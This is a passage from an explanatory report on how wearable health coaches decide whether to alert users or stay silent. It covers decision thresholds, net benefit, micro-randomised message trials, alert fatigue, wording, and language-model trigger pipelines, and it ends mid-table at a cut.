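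B depends on what the alert changes. Even an alert about a serious disease has a small B if the user already has an appointment, or if treatment would work just as well a month later. Overdiagnosis also lowers B, because B is an average over all correct alerts, including those that lead to treatment the user never needed. C includes worry, time, unnecessary tests and the chance that the user ignores the next alert.

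Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same risk twice. For an atrial fibrillation (AF) alert, p is the probability of AF, and the risk of stroke belongs in B. Once AF is certain, the treatment decision needs a different threshold, based on the risk of stroke. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives a similar example. A drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by 10%, but causes an equally harmful side effect in 1% of patients, is worthwhile only for patients whose risk is above 10%. If the drug cuts the risk by 20%, the threshold falls to 5%. A better treatment therefore makes it worthwhile to alert more people.

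### Three cases

For a given probability p, an alert is justified when the ratio of B to C is greater than (1 − p) / p. Developers can often judge that ratio more easily than B and C themselves.

Suppose an infection starts on 0.3% of nights, and the user's heart rate rises by at least 6 beats per minute on 30% of those nights and 2.3% of others. If it averages 62 beats per minute one night instead of 56, the probability of an infection is about 4%. Most such infections are colds, and a day's notice of a cold may do three times as much good as a needless message does harm. The coach should then speak only if the probability is above 25%, so it should stay silent. The guess of three doesn't have to be accurate, because the benefit would have to be about 25 times the harm to change the answer. It might be that large if the user is about to visit a frail parent.

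The second case is a suspected infection with the 4–10% predictive value found at Northwell. The two figures cover different conditions, and the rule can include both by adding up their benefits. Of the 665 alerts, 29 coincided with COVID-19, 34 with another respiratory infection and 602 with neither. Alerts are worthwhile if

29 × B(COVID-19) + 34 × B(other infection) > 602 × C

If detecting another infection is worth 3C, detecting COVID-19 has to be worth at least 17C. That is plausible for a nurse who might otherwise infect patients. Northwell also kept C low. Esmaeilpour and colleagues report that tests were free and participants received $25 for each trip to a laboratory for a COVID-19 test. Even so, six people said they left at least partly because of the study's burden. For someone who lives alone and works from home, 17C is hard to justify, so the coach should stay silent unless it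 can suggest something less burdensome than a laboratory visit.

In the third case, the user's monthly average heart rate has risen from 56 to 60.5 over three months. With an SD of 3 and a night-to-night correlation of 0.5, chance would produce such a gap less than once in 1,000 comparisons, so the rise is almost certainly real. The cause may still be harmless, such as a new medicine or less exercise. Suppose there is a 5% probability of a treatable condition the user doesn't know about, such as an overactive thyroid, and finding it would do 30 times as much good as a needless check-up would do harm. The coach should then speak, because 5% is above the resulting threshold of 3%.

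The first and third cases have almost the same probabilities but different values of B, so the coach should speak in the third and stay silent in the first.

### Cheap tests, untreatable conditions and emergencies

Suppose the coach could advise a user with a suspected COVID-19 infection to stay at home for a few days. If the benefit of staying at home when infected (B) is nine times the harm of staying at home when not infected (C), the coach should give this advice only when the probability of infection is at least 10%. With a home test, the user has to stay at home only if the result is positive. Pauker and Kassirer replace the single threshold with two in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). The doctor does nothing below the lower threshold, uses a test result to decide between the two, and treats without testing above the upper one.

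If t is the cost of taking the test, including the interruption, suggesting it beats silence when

p × sensitivity × B > (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) × C + t

Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 99%, and taking it is a tenth as burdensome as staying at home needlessly (t = 0.1C). The lower threshold is then 1.7% and the upper one 24%, so at a 4% probability of COVID-19 the coach should suggest a test but not advise staying at home. If taking the test is instead half as burdensome as staying at home needlessly, the lower threshold rises to 8% and the coach should stay silent at 4%.

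When a condition can't be treated, B depends almost entirely on whether the user would want to know. Some people would, because it gives them time to plan. If the user would gain nothing from knowing, B is close to zero and the threshold approaches 100%. The malaria paper uses the term "decision threshold" partly because it also covers decisions such as whether to tell a patient about an untreatable disease. The coach should ask about the user's wishes during setup, because asking after a detection would reveal that it had found something.

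Because delay is dangerous in a cardiac arrest, an alarm can be justified even at a very low probability, but detectors also raise many false ones. Hup, Bouchnaf and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Effect of a grace period on false alarm rates* that two published detectors would each raise more than 500 false alarms a year per wearer. They tested a grace period, in which the wearer can cancel an alarm before the watch contacts emergency services. The 25 participants, who wore a watch for a day, would have cancelled 98.3% of vibrating alarms within 10 seconds and 99.6% within 20 seconds. A 20-second grace period would leave about two false calls per wearer each year.

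Each extra 10 seconds of delay reduces the chance of survival by about 1%, based on a 6% fall per minute. Waiting 20 seconds is therefore worthwhile, but waiting much longer is not. Hup and colleagues estimate that the 35 seconds proposed by Google Research would further reduce the number of survivors by 1.5% to 2.5% while preventing few additional false calls. Their participants were awake, expected the alarms and could win a bonus for speed, so ordinary wearers would probably cancel fewer alarms.

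As Hup and colleagues suspect, even two false calls per wearer each year may be too many. If one wearer in 1,000 has a cardiac arrest each year, emergency services would receive about 2,000 false calls for every real one. To justify these calls, B would have to be about 2,000 times the harm of a wasted call, but most people who have a cardiac arrest die even when treated.

### Waiting another night

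Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of software that offers unrequested help, that staying silent leaves the option of speaking later. The simple threshold ignores this option because it assumes that the coach must speak now or never. A coach should therefore speak now only if doing so is worth more than waiting for more data and then deciding whether to speak.

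In the earlier example of a night 7.5 beats above baseline, the probability of illness was 10%. The next night would be at least 6 beats above baseline in 72% of cases of illness and 19% of cases of chance. With B at nine times C, an immediate alert gains nothing on average, because 10% is exactly the threshold. If the coach waits and speaks only after a second high night, the expected gain is

0.10 × 0.72 × 9C − 0.90 × 0.19 × C = 0.48C

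This assumes the alert is just as useful a day later. Waiting remains worthwhile unless the delay reduces B by nearly three-quarters. If the probability of illness had been 20% after the first night, an immediate alert would gain 1.0C and waiting would gain 1.14C. Waiting would then be worthwhile only if a day's delay reduced B by less than 11%.

A week's delay does almost no harm when a thyroid problem is developing slowly. But early warning may be the only benefit of an alert about a cold, so waiting for a second night of high readings can make the alert more reliable but useless. In that case, the coach should stay silent on both nights.

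### Asking first

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research applied the same decision theory to software that interrupts people. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes his program LookOut, which read incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut did nothing, asked the user or opened the calendar, depending on this probability. Asking does less harm than an unwanted action but is less useful than a wanted one, so it is the best option when the probability falls between two thresholds.

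Let C be the harm from a false alert, and suppose an alert does 9C of good when something is wrong. A question does only 7C of good, because some users ignore it or answer incorrectly, but it does just 0.2C of harm when nothing is wrong. The coach should then ask when the probability that something is wrong is between about 3% and 29%, and send an alert when it is higher.

For the three-month rise in heart rate, the coach could ask whether the user has started a medicine or changed their exercise. Suppose such a change explains 70% of the harmless rises, and users with an undiagnosed condition all answer no. A "no" then raises the probability of a condition from 5% to 15%, while a "yes" usually makes a check-up unnecessary. Tang and colleagues note that a question has no value as information if no answer would change what happens next. A coach that will recommend a check-up whatever the user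 answers should recommend it without asking.

Asking the patient first can also protect emergency services from false calls. *Randomized Controlled Trial to Assess the Feasibility of a Novel Clinical Decision Support System* reports a trial of remote monitoring in which wearables produced 405 severe alerts. The system passed an alert to emergency services only if the patient confirmed it, which happened five times, and none of the five patients needed further care. No patient had a serious event, so the trial doesn't show how well asking for confirmation would work in a real emergency. An unconscious patient can't answer, so a cardiac arrest detector has to call emergency services if it gets no response.

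### A budget of alerts

C can rise with every false alert. In the Pulsewatch trial, almost all of the fall in perceived health occurred among people who had received more than two false alerts. A coach that judges each alert separately can therefore send more alerts than the user will tolerate, even if each one passes its threshold.

A developer can set a yearly budget, so that alerts compete for limited places. Tang and colleagues express such limits as a price. If each alert has an additional price s, the coach speaks only when

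p × B − (1 − p) × C > s

The threshold becomes (C + s) / (B + C). If B is nine times C and s equals C, it rises from 10% to 20%. The developer can test different values of s on past data until the expected number of alerts fits the budget.

Requiring each alert to meet a minimum expected benefit is safer than capping the number of alerts, because important alerts can always get through. Under a cap of four alerts a year, minor deviations could use up the allowance by March, and the coach would have to stay silent for the rest of the year, whatever it found. Emergency alerts should be exempt from either rule.

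The best direct evidence for budgets comes from outside health care. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested eight language models on customer-service tasks with simulated users. Without a limit, the models asked an average of 2.84 questions per session. Limits of one to three questions reduced the burden on the user's attention by 36–73% and kept 86–94% of the task reward. The burden measure gave more weight to questions that were hard to read or not worth asking. When a model also checked each question against a memory of the user's earlier answers, the burden fell by another 13%.

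A health coach could use the same check to avoid asking about wine that the user has already logged. The percentages may not apply to health coaching, though, because failed shopping tasks are all about equally serious, while a single missed illness can outweigh the benefit of many correct decisions to stay silent.

### Comparing alert policies on real data

Decision curve analysis extends the threshold rule from single alerts to whole policies. It uses a score called net benefit, for which *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the formula

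net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × pₜ / (1 − pₜ)

Here n is the number of people, or the number of user-days for a coach, and pₜ is the threshold probability. The last factor puts false alerts on the same scale as true ones. At a threshold of 10%, nine false alerts cancel out one true alert, and at 20%, four false alerts do. Silence scores zero, so a policy with a negative score is worse than never speaking.

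A decision curve plots net benefit against a range of thresholds, so the developer can see which policy is best for users with different preferences.

The Northwell data can be used to compare two policies. The first sends all 569 alerts that had a questionnaire, 63 of which coincided with an infection. The second, described earlier, holds back the 271 alerts that had another possible explanation, such as stress or alcohol. In the best case, it loses no true alerts. In a less favourable case, a third of the people with infections also had such an explanation, so it loses 21. The table shows the net benefit in true alerts, without dividing by n.

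| Threshold | Silence | Send all | Hold back, no infections lost | Hold back, a third lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 53 | 58 | 37 |
| 5% | 0 | 36 | 51 | 30 |
| 10% | 0 | 7 | 37 | 16 |
| 20% | 0 | −64 | 4 | −17 |

At a threshold of 10%, holding some alerts back is better even if it misses a third of the infections. At 5% or less, it is better only if it misses fewer than that. Someone who lives with a cancer patient might prefer a low threshold and want every alert, while a user with a threshold of 20% would do about as well with no alerts. Before choosing to hold alerts back, a developer would need to find out how many infections this policy misses.

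*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reviews 32 performance measures and lists a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit, among the few essential to report. However, net benefit counts every true alert as equally valuable, so an overdiagnosed case of AF scores the same as one whose treatment prevents a stroke.

### Objections to the rule

Nobody can measure B and C precisely, and they differ between users. But any policy that sends some alerts and withholds others implies a ratio between B and C, and that ratio is harder to correct if it is unstated. Vickers and colleagues similarly argue that a medical model's predicted risk of 40% can't guide a decision if nobody knows whether that is high or low.

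Rough values are often enough. If a user minds needless alerts twice as much as the developer assumed, a threshold of 10% rises to 18%, which would not change the decision about the one-night rise. Developers can also ask users how many needless messages they would accept for one useful warning. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* explores a similar approach with doctors, who already weigh such harms intuitively. For example, they may treat suspected malaria at a low probability but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy. LookOut let users set the two thresholds. A health coach could do the same for minor alerts, with a default for people who never open the settings.

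Poorly calibrated probabilities are a more serious problem. If the coach estimates a 12% chance of infection when the true figure is 4%, it will send alerts that would fail its own test at the true probability. Vickers and colleagues show that a model can rank patients well by risk and still do harm. If a model divides every risk by ten, the ranking stays the same, but a patient with a 40% risk of aggressive cancer is told the risk is 4% and may refuse a biopsy.

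*PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in software that offers unrequested help with coding, writing and daily life. With uncalibrated probabilities, a fixed threshold of 50% caught 92% of the occasions for help, and 72% of the offers were right. A threshold calculated from the relative weight of the two errors caught only 39%, and 60% of the offers were right. By these figures, the calculated threshold would not have been the best choice under any weighting, because either the fixed threshold or complete silence would have had a higher net benefit.

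A developer can group past alerts with similar scores and use the share that were right as p, instead of the model's stated probability. The developer needs to update this share regularly as the base rate changes. If the developer has no such data for a type of alert, the coach should not present a score as a probability and should keep to responses that do little harm if they are wrong.

Another worry is that the rule lets small burdens on millions of people outweigh large benefits to a few, or the reverse. Suppose ten million users receive an alert that is right once in 1,000 times, and each false alert wastes ten minutes. For each person helped, other users lose a total of about a week. Before the alert, nobody knows who will benefit, so each user accepts a small, likely loss of time in return for a small chance of a large benefit. Many people would choose that for themselves, even if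 weighing a life against millions of brief annoyances may seem wrong in principle.

This reply fails when an alert harms other people. *From wrist to heart* notes that more than half of the people who received an alert in the Apple Heart Study contacted a health care provider. Johnson and colleagues argue that ECG monitoring is limited, and that people who have recently had a stroke often get less than guidelines recommend. Monitoring finds AF in 15–24% of these patients. If a healthy 40-year-old's alert delays monitoring for one of them, C has to include the harm to that patient, and that harm grows as more people receive alerts. Johnson and colleagues suggest offering long-term monitoring to alerted people at high risk of stroke or heart failure and letting AI analyse the recordings. This would reduce the demand on staff, although they estimate that the AI would give a false positive in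 8% of week-long recordings, compared with 3% for technicians.

When a coach stays silent, it doesn't learn what it missed, a problem Tang and colleagues call selective feedback. If the coach learns only from the responses it gets, it will come to favour alerts that users readily accept, which may not be the ones that improve their health.

The best remedy is to collect information on silent days too. If a developer with 100,000 users sends a short health question on a random 1% of silent days, each user gets three or four a year. If everyone answers, the developer receives about 1,000 answers a day, and at the 0.3% rate used above, three of them would come from people with a new infection. The coach can also record the alerts it would have sent at a lower threshold, so that the developer can compare them with later diagnoses if users agree to share those. Similarly, in manual mode, LookOut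 could show a small red check mark whenever it would otherwise have acted, and users could choose to look at its suggestion.

Neither method shows whether an alert would have helped. Testing that takes a micro-randomised trial, like the one described earlier for advice to rest. Such a trial is easiest to justify for minor deviations close to the threshold, where speaking and staying silent have nearly equal expected value. It would be wrong to withhold a warning of a suspected emergency for the sake of an experiment.

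### Default responses

*From continuous signals to accountable care* (Krieger, 2026) proposes a framework for monitoring older adults in which the response to a change depends on its size, how long it lasts, whether several signals agree and what else is happening to the patient. Krieger describes an alert as "a request for attention, not a diagnosis". Before a system sends one, its developers should decide who receives it, how quickly that person should review it, what would confirm it and what happens next. The framework is conceptual, and nobody has yet tested whether it improves care.

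The table below applies the threshold rule. Certainty means the probability that something is wrong, not the probability that the reading has changed. The responses are starting points that developers should test by measuring their net benefit and that users can adjust. They assume that the user has not reported symptoms that need urgent care.

| Urgency | Can the user or a helper act? | Certainty | Example | Default response |
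|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Yes | High | Dangerously low blood oxygen in an unresponsive wearer | Call for help |
| Minutes | Yes | Low | Possible loss of pulse | Sound a vibrating alarm, and call for help if the wearer does not cancel it within 10–20 seconds |
| Days | Yes | High | Repeated irregular pulse readings in a 70-year-old | Notify, and suggest an ECG |
| Days | Yes | Low | Several metrics that suggest an infection | Ask about symptoms and exposure, and suggest a home test if one is cheap; otherwise wait a night |
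| Weeks | Yes | High | Signs of hypertension in a user over 60 | Notify once, and suggest a week of cuff readings |
| Weeks | Yes | Low | Three-month rise in resting heart rate | Ask one question, and suggest a check-up if the answer does not explain the rise |
| Little or none | Hardly | High | A cold in a user who already has symptoms | Record, and answer if asked |
| Little or none | Hardly | Low | One night 6 beats above baseline | Record, and answer if asked |
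| Any | No | Any | Suspected untreatable condition | Follow the choice the user made during setup |

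## Timing, channel and wording of a message

A coach with good reason to suggest a check-up can still send the message at a bad moment, through a channel where the user won't see it, or in words that frighten them. Researchers in mobile health (mHealth) have spent a decade testing messages on phones and watches, mainly by comparing sending a message with sending nothing.

### Testing messages against silence

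An ordinary trial assigns each person once, for instance to an app with messages or an app without them. A micro-randomised trial makes a new random choice every time a message could go out. The software either sends one or does nothing, often several times a day for weeks, and a sensor or a question then measures the result. Klasnja et al. proposed the design in 2015 because theories of behaviour rarely specify exactly when a message should arrive. The effect of a message is

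effect = average outcome after sending − average outcome after silence

Because moments are randomly assigned to get a message or not, the two groups are alike on average in time of day, weather and everything else. The second term therefore directly measures what happens when the software stays silent. A developer who records only what users do after an alert doesn't have this measurement.

HeartSteps, an app that encourages sedentary people to walk, is the best-known example. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) describes its first trial, which lasted 42 days and supplied data on 37 people. Five times a day, at times the participant chose, the app had a 30% chance of suggesting a short walk, a 30% chance of suggesting a brief movement such as stretching, and a 40% chance of staying silent. It always stayed silent if the person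 seemed to be driving or was already walking. A wristband counted steps over the 30 minutes after each of the five times.

In the HeartSteps trial, a suggestion increased the step count by an average of 14%, or about 35 steps (95% confidence interval −1% to 31%). A model that assumes a steady decline estimates the increase at 66% on the first day and 16% halfway through the trial. In the same model, the effect reaches zero around day 29, after which suggestions reduce walking. It is more likely that the decline levelled off, but the effect clearly faded early. In the next version of HeartSteps, an algorithm made suggestions less likely when their effect seemed to be declining.

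The trial measured the effect of withholding a single message from people who were receiving many others. Qian and colleagues point out that a message may affect someone who gets four a day differently from someone who gets one every other day. If frequent messages wear people out, they are worn out at the moments without a message too, so comparing those moments with the others would not show the harm. Measuring it requires a separate group that gets no messages.

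### Later trials

Four later trials used the same design. VALENTINE sent activity texts to patients in cardiac rehabilitation, a supervised exercise programme for people with heart disease (Atluri, Gupta and colleagues, 2026, *Characteristics of Tailored Text Messages Associated With Increased Physical Activity*). myBPmyLife prompted people with high blood pressure to walk or choose less salty food (Golbus, Dorsch and colleagues, 2026, *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake*). StayWell texted tips from psychotherapy to people recruited late in the COVID-19 pandemic, most of them under stress (Figueroa, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Personalizing digital mental health*). The oldest trial tested reminders from Drink Less, a British app for cutting down on alcohol (Bell, Garnett and colleagues, 2023, *How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App*).

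| Trial | People | Chance of a message | Effect compared with silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HeartSteps | 37 | 60%, five times a day | 14% more steps in 30 minutes (not significant) |
| VALENTINE, first 30 days | 108 | 25%, four times a day | Steps in an hour: 17% more with a Fitbit, 10% more with an Apple Watch (not significant) |
| myBPmyLife | 287 | 25%, four times a day | 1% more steps in an hour, 7% fewer low-salt choices in a day (neither significant) |
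| StayWell | 373 | 86%, once a day | Mood at most 0.06 points better on a nine-point scale (not significant) |
| Drink Less | 350 | 60%, once a day | 3.5 times as likely to open the app within an hour |

The only large effect in the table is on opening an app. In myBPmyLife, too, diet prompts nearly doubled app use within the hour but did not improve the food choices people recorded. Some good choices may have gone unrecorded, and prompts could work too slowly for the trial to detect. Over six months, the app and prompts together increased walking and reduced salt intake, but blood pressure fell no more than in the control group. VALENTINE's package of app and texts did not improve walking distance at six months, according to *A randomized trial of a mobile health intervention to augment cardiac rehabilitation*. A developer should therefore not judge a coach's messages by how many users open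 them, a measure on which an alarming message would probably do very well.

StayWell shows how easily a developer can misjudge the effect of message timing without a comparison to sending no message. Mood ratings were slightly higher when the message slot fell between 3 and 6 p.m., and in their abstract Figueroa and colleagues describe afternoon messages as more effective. But in their detailed results, they attribute the difference to the time of day itself, whichever message people received. Two of the six kinds of tip worked less well in the late afternoon.

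All five trials tested prompts to do something, such as walk or fill in a diary, and none tested a warning that something in the user's health data looks unusual. A warning is rarer and gives the user more reason to read it, but it can also cause worry, which step counts don't measure. The percentages in the table are therefore a poor guide to how people would respond to a warning.

### How often and at what moment

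None of the five trials compared frequent messages with rare ones, so they give only indirect evidence about frequency. In myBPmyLife, which sent about one message a day, the effect on app use shrank over six months but didn't disappear. Bell and colleagues found no significant decline over 30 days, but they recruited only 350 of the 1,200 people they had planned for this part of the trial, so they could easily have missed a decline. The effect of messages is likely to fade somewhat over time, but how quickly probably depends on the message.

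Evidence on whether messages drive people away is weaker still. The Drink Less trial had two extra groups, one with no notifications (98 people) and one with a daily reminder (121 people). The time before users stopped opening the app for at least a week did not differ significantly between the groups, but Bell and colleagues had wanted 400 people in each. In a trial of a gambling app, the share of participants using it fell from 98.3% in the first week to 48.3% in the fourth (*Acceptability of the content and functionality of a just-in-time adaptive intervention*). That fall can't be attributed to the prompts, because people abandon health apps for many reasons and the trial had no group without prompts for comparison.

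A coach that learns from users' reactions needs to account for delayed harm. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm for ADAPT, a planned nine-month trial of activity suggestions. In the paper's model, a suggestion can improve how people feel about exercise by the end of the week. It can also lead them to open the app and wear the tracker less, which makes the app seem less useful and worsens their feelings about exercise a week later. An algorithm that learned only from the first hour after each suggestion would miss this harm and probably send too many. The ADAPT algorithm also keeps the chance of sending a suggestion between 10% and 90%, so it continues to collect data on what happens when it sends nothing.

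Receptivity means that a person is able and willing to take in a message at a given moment. Researchers measure it by what share of messages people answer and how quickly, as in *Real-World Receptivity to Adaptive Mental Health Interventions* (2025), or by asking after each prompt whether the time and place were suitable, as in *Exploring the Receptivity and Feasibility of Just-In-Time Support for Healthy Food Choices*. Missing answers are hard to interpret, but *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that they can signal disengagement, so a coach shouldn't treat them as neutral.

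In VALENTINE, the time of day a text arrived (morning, lunch, afternoon or evening) made no consistent difference. But the participants had chosen the times themselves and had probably avoided the worst ones. A coach can also ask users when they want non-urgent messages. It should send each message when the user can act on it. For example, a suggestion to book a check-up is more useful on a weekday morning than at midnight.

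### Alert fatigue

Bedside monitors in hospitals sound so often for events that need no action that staff may respond slowly or turn alarms off. Prescribing software has a similar problem, and doctors dismiss most of its warnings about drug interactions. Many of those dismissals are correct because the doctor already knows about the risk, so a high dismissal rate doesn't prove that doctors are tired of warnings. Still, they may dismiss a serious warning along with the trivial ones.

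The closest consumer evidence comes from glucose monitors, which people with diabetes wear day and night. *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit* (Giza, Kotanidou and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies of children with type 1 diabetes and their families. In one survey, about 25% of parents said they did not respond to repeated alarms. In another study, half of the people who had stopped using their monitor gave too many alarms as a reason. Estimates of how common alarm fatigue is ranged from zero to 60%, partly because the studies measured it differently.

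These families also benefit from the alarms, which can prevent dangerously low blood sugar. Healthy watch wearers have less reason to put up with interruptions, so they may lose patience sooner. Even among heart patients who monitored themselves at home, 6 of 34 felt overwhelmed by repeated reminders and notifications (*Patient-Reported Experiences With Long-Term Lifestyle Self-Monitoring in Heart Disease*).

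Fatigue can cancel out the advantage of a more sensitive detector. Suppose each false alert makes a user 5% less likely to act on the next one. Detector A catches 80% of infections and sends eight false alerts a year, while detector B catches 60% and sends two. After a year, the share of infections that a detector catches and the user acts on is

A: 0.80 × 0.95⁸ = 53%

B: 0.60 × 0.95² = 54%

The 5% is invented, and a developer would have to measure the real figure. But this calculation shows why a detector's sensitivity in a validation study can overstate how much it helps after a year of use.

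Waiting for a deviation to persist before alerting the user can reduce alarm fatigue. Giza and colleagues describe a simulation in which a tighter glucose target would have triggered 22% to 41% more alarms. Waiting for three consecutive readings outside the target limited the increase. NightSignal's two-night rule similarly filters out short-lived rises in heart rate.

### Notification, daily view or monthly summary

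A coach can also interrupt users less by using a quieter channel, such as the morning breathing figure and monthly summary that Thng describes in Google's Health Guardian.

The table shows how much certainty waiting adds. It assumes a well-established baseline, a night-to-night SD of 3 beats per minute and a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring nights. A rise stands out if the average over the waiting period is more than 2 SDs above baseline, where the SD is that of averages over the same number of nights.

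| | One night | Weekly average | Monthly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest rise that stands out | 6 beats | 3.5 beats | 1.9 beats |
| Chance findings a year | 8 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Wait for the result | Until morning | Up to a week | Up to a month |

A monthly summary can report a much smaller lasting change with far fewer false alarms, but it misses short events. Two feverish nights at 6 beats per minute above baseline raise the monthly average by only 0.4 beats. A lasting change can also take more than a month to show up. If a lasting rise of 3 beats begins in the middle of a month, that month's average goes up by 1.5 beats, which is too little to stand out, so the rise first appears in the next summary, about 45 days after it began.

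That delay does little harm when blood pressure or insulin resistance is changing slowly, but it makes a warning about an infection useless. A summary also needs its own filter. If it covers five independent trends and flags any that moves beyond 2 SDs, about one summary in five will contain a chance finding, the same rate as for five nightly metrics. The share will be much higher if the summary highlights even the slightest changes, as Mehta reports that Google's does.

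A daily view in the app doesn't interrupt the user, and a coach that provides one without sending notifications about it is still silent in the sense used here. But the user has to open the app to see it, and people with a condition that causes no symptoms have little reason to look. A daily view is therefore more useful for curious users than for detecting high blood pressure.

Users can miss notifications. The HeartSteps team planned two suggestions a day, but a pilot showed that people missed about one a day because their phones were in a bag or coat pocket. The team raised the average to three so that people would see two. For a health alert, it would be better to keep the message in the app until the user reads it and repeat it only if it is urgent.

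Other people may also see or hear an alert. Giza and colleagues report that glucose alarms embarrassed adolescents at school and social events. A coach can keep the lock-screen text neutral, such as "Your summary is ready", and put the details in the app.

### Wording

Small changes in wording made little difference to how well the prompts worked in these trials. Drink Less compared its standard reminder with 30 new messages about how parts of the app could help, and both worked about equally well. Using the recipient's name made no significant difference in VALENTINE. The wording of a warning probably matters more because it affects what users believe about their health.

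Counts are usually easier to understand than percentages. In 1990s experiments, the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage found that people were much better at working out what a positive test result meant when the information came as counts. A count also makes clear which group it refers to, while a "10% risk" could mean 10% of alerts, users or nights.

Relative risks can be accurate and still mislead. With the infection detector described earlier, an alert raises the probability of a new infection from 0.3% to 11%. A coach could correctly tell the user that an infection is 36 times as likely as on an ordinary day. The coach would be more helpful if it said that about 11 of every 100 people who get this alert have an infection and 89 don't.

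A message should mention likely harmless causes, but users may use one to dismiss a real problem. It should therefore also state what would change the assessment, such as a second night of high readings or a new symptom. A single next step with a time frame is easier to follow than a list of options.

The coach should name a disease only if researchers have validated the detector for that disease and the developer knows how often its alerts are right. Apple's hypertension notification meets this standard. Google's Unusual trends experiment does not, because Google has not validated it for any health outcome. If the user asks about a particular disease, the coach should still answer truthfully.

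In *Messages and Notifications for the “OA Coach” Knee Osteoarthritis Self-Management Mobile App*, reviewers of the app's messages objected to technical terms and to slang such as "crush it". They wanted messages to focus on the person instead of the device.

The two messages below concern the user whose average heart rate during sleep rose from 56 to 60.5 beats per minute over three months. This is a poor version:

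> WARNING: Abnormal heart rate! Your watch has detected an 8% surge in your resting heart rate. This can be a sign of thyroid disease, anaemia or heart failure. Monitor your heart rate closely and consult a doctor.

This one is better:

> Your heart rate during sleep averaged 60.5 beats per minute this month, up from 56 three months ago. Common reasons include a new medicine or less exercise. Of 100 people with a rise like this, about 5 have a condition that needs treatment. Have you started a medicine or exercised less since then? If not, book a routine check-up in the next few weeks. If you faint or have chest pain, get medical help straight away.

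The poor version calls the heart rate abnormal, although 60.5 is an ordinary value and only the change is unusual. "8% surge" omits the actual numbers and the fact that the change took three months. The software detected a rise but not its cause, so it has no grounds for naming three diseases. Advice to monitor the heart closely could start the loop of checking and worry described earlier, and "consult a doctor" leaves the user unsure whether to call that night.

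In the better version, the coach gives both averages and asks whether a common explanation applies before suggesting a check-up. The 5 in 100 figure is the probability assumed earlier for this case. A real coach would need data from similar users to give such a figure, and without that data the developer should leave the sentence out. The message is too long for a watch, so the notification could say only that the monthly heart rate summary includes a question.

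Developers can test such wording by randomly assigning different versions to users. Everyone still gets the warning, so the test avoids the ethical problem of withholding it. If 30% of users book a check-up after one version, detecting an increase to 36% with another would take about 960 alerts for each version. The developer should also ask how worried users felt and whether they understood how likely a serious cause was, because a message might lead more people to book just by frightening them more.

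## How language-model coaches make the choice

A language model could write either of those messages in seconds, but running a large model on every new reading would be slow and expensive. Developers therefore usually put simpler software in front of it:

1. A cheap statistical trigger, such as a limit on a z-score, checks each new reading.
2. When the trigger fires, the software starts the language model.
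3. The model gathers context, such as earlier readings, past alerts, the user's notes or a medical guideline.
4. It judges how urgent the finding is.
5. It writes a message or withholds one.
6. The software stores the alert, which helps it avoid repeats and lets the coach answer questions about it later.

On most days the trigger doesn't fire, and the coach stays silent because of a limit that a developer or the model set in advance. When the model runs, some systems require it to send a message.

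### Fixed rules and a model that judges urgency

*VitalAgent* uses fixed rules to determine when to stay silent. The software divides an ECG recording into 10-second windows and checks each one for atrial fibrillation (AF). Three consecutive windows with strong signs of AF trigger an alert. The software then holds back further alerts about the same event until 20 seconds have passed without AF.

Developers can add a language model to rate urgency. It receives a summary of the current window and the past five minutes, and it can look up clinical guidelines. Its prompt includes a warning about alert fatigue and allows it to answer that no alert is necessary. But if the rules have confirmed atrial fibrillation, the software sends the alert regardless of the model's answer. The model can only raise the urgency, which makes the software send alerts it would otherwise have held back as repeats.

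The researchers tested four versions on 90 hours of recordings from 69 people, which included 47 episodes of atrial fibrillation (AF). The false alert counts below are calculated from the published hourly rates and the 82 hours for which the true rhythm was known.

| Version | AF episodes with a new alert | False alerts | False alerts per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat-timing rules | 24 of 47 | 337 | 4.1 |
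| ECG model | 12 of 47 | 17 | 0.2 |
| ECG model and timing rules | 12 of 47 | 278 | 3.4 |
| ECG model, timing rules and language model | 15 of 47 | 317 | 3.9 |

Adding the language model produced alerts for three more episodes and also 39 more false alerts. By the threshold rule, adding it is worthwhile only if each extra correct alert does at least 13 times as much good as a false one does harm.

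With the ECG model alone, 35 episodes brought no new alert, mostly because of the rule against repeat alerts, which many users would welcome. In 21 of them, the software had detected AF but was still treating it as part of an earlier event. The other 14 never produced three confirming windows in a row, and 11 of those lasted less than 30 seconds.

Even the version with the fewest false alerts would send about five false alerts a day. That is only a rough guide to ordinary use, because the recordings averaged 1.3 hours per person and came from datasets chosen for their AF labels. Still, waiting longer can make a large difference. Apple's watch, which needs more than an hour of irregular readings, alerted only 0.5% of wearers over about four months.

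### Triggers that a model writes in advance

*HiMe* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a health agent that people can run on their own hardware. The user explains in plain language what to look out for, and the language model turns this into a trigger by choosing a signal, a limit, a time window and a minimum gap between alerts. Ordinary code then checks every reading against the trigger, so the model has made the main decision about when to stay silent before it receives the reading. When the trigger fires, the model analyses the data in several steps and sends the result to the user's phone and watch.

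Liu and colleagues compared these triggers with polling, in which the same model analysed the data every five minutes. They replayed recordings from 15 people and injected 47 anomalies for each model, such as a sudden jump in heart rate or a fall in blood oxygen to 86%. Another language model judged whether the analysis had reported each anomaly.

| Model | Recall with polling | Recall with triggers | Reduction in tokens processed |
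|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7b | 0% | 29% | 121-fold |
| Qwen3-8b | 69% | 89% | 76-fold |
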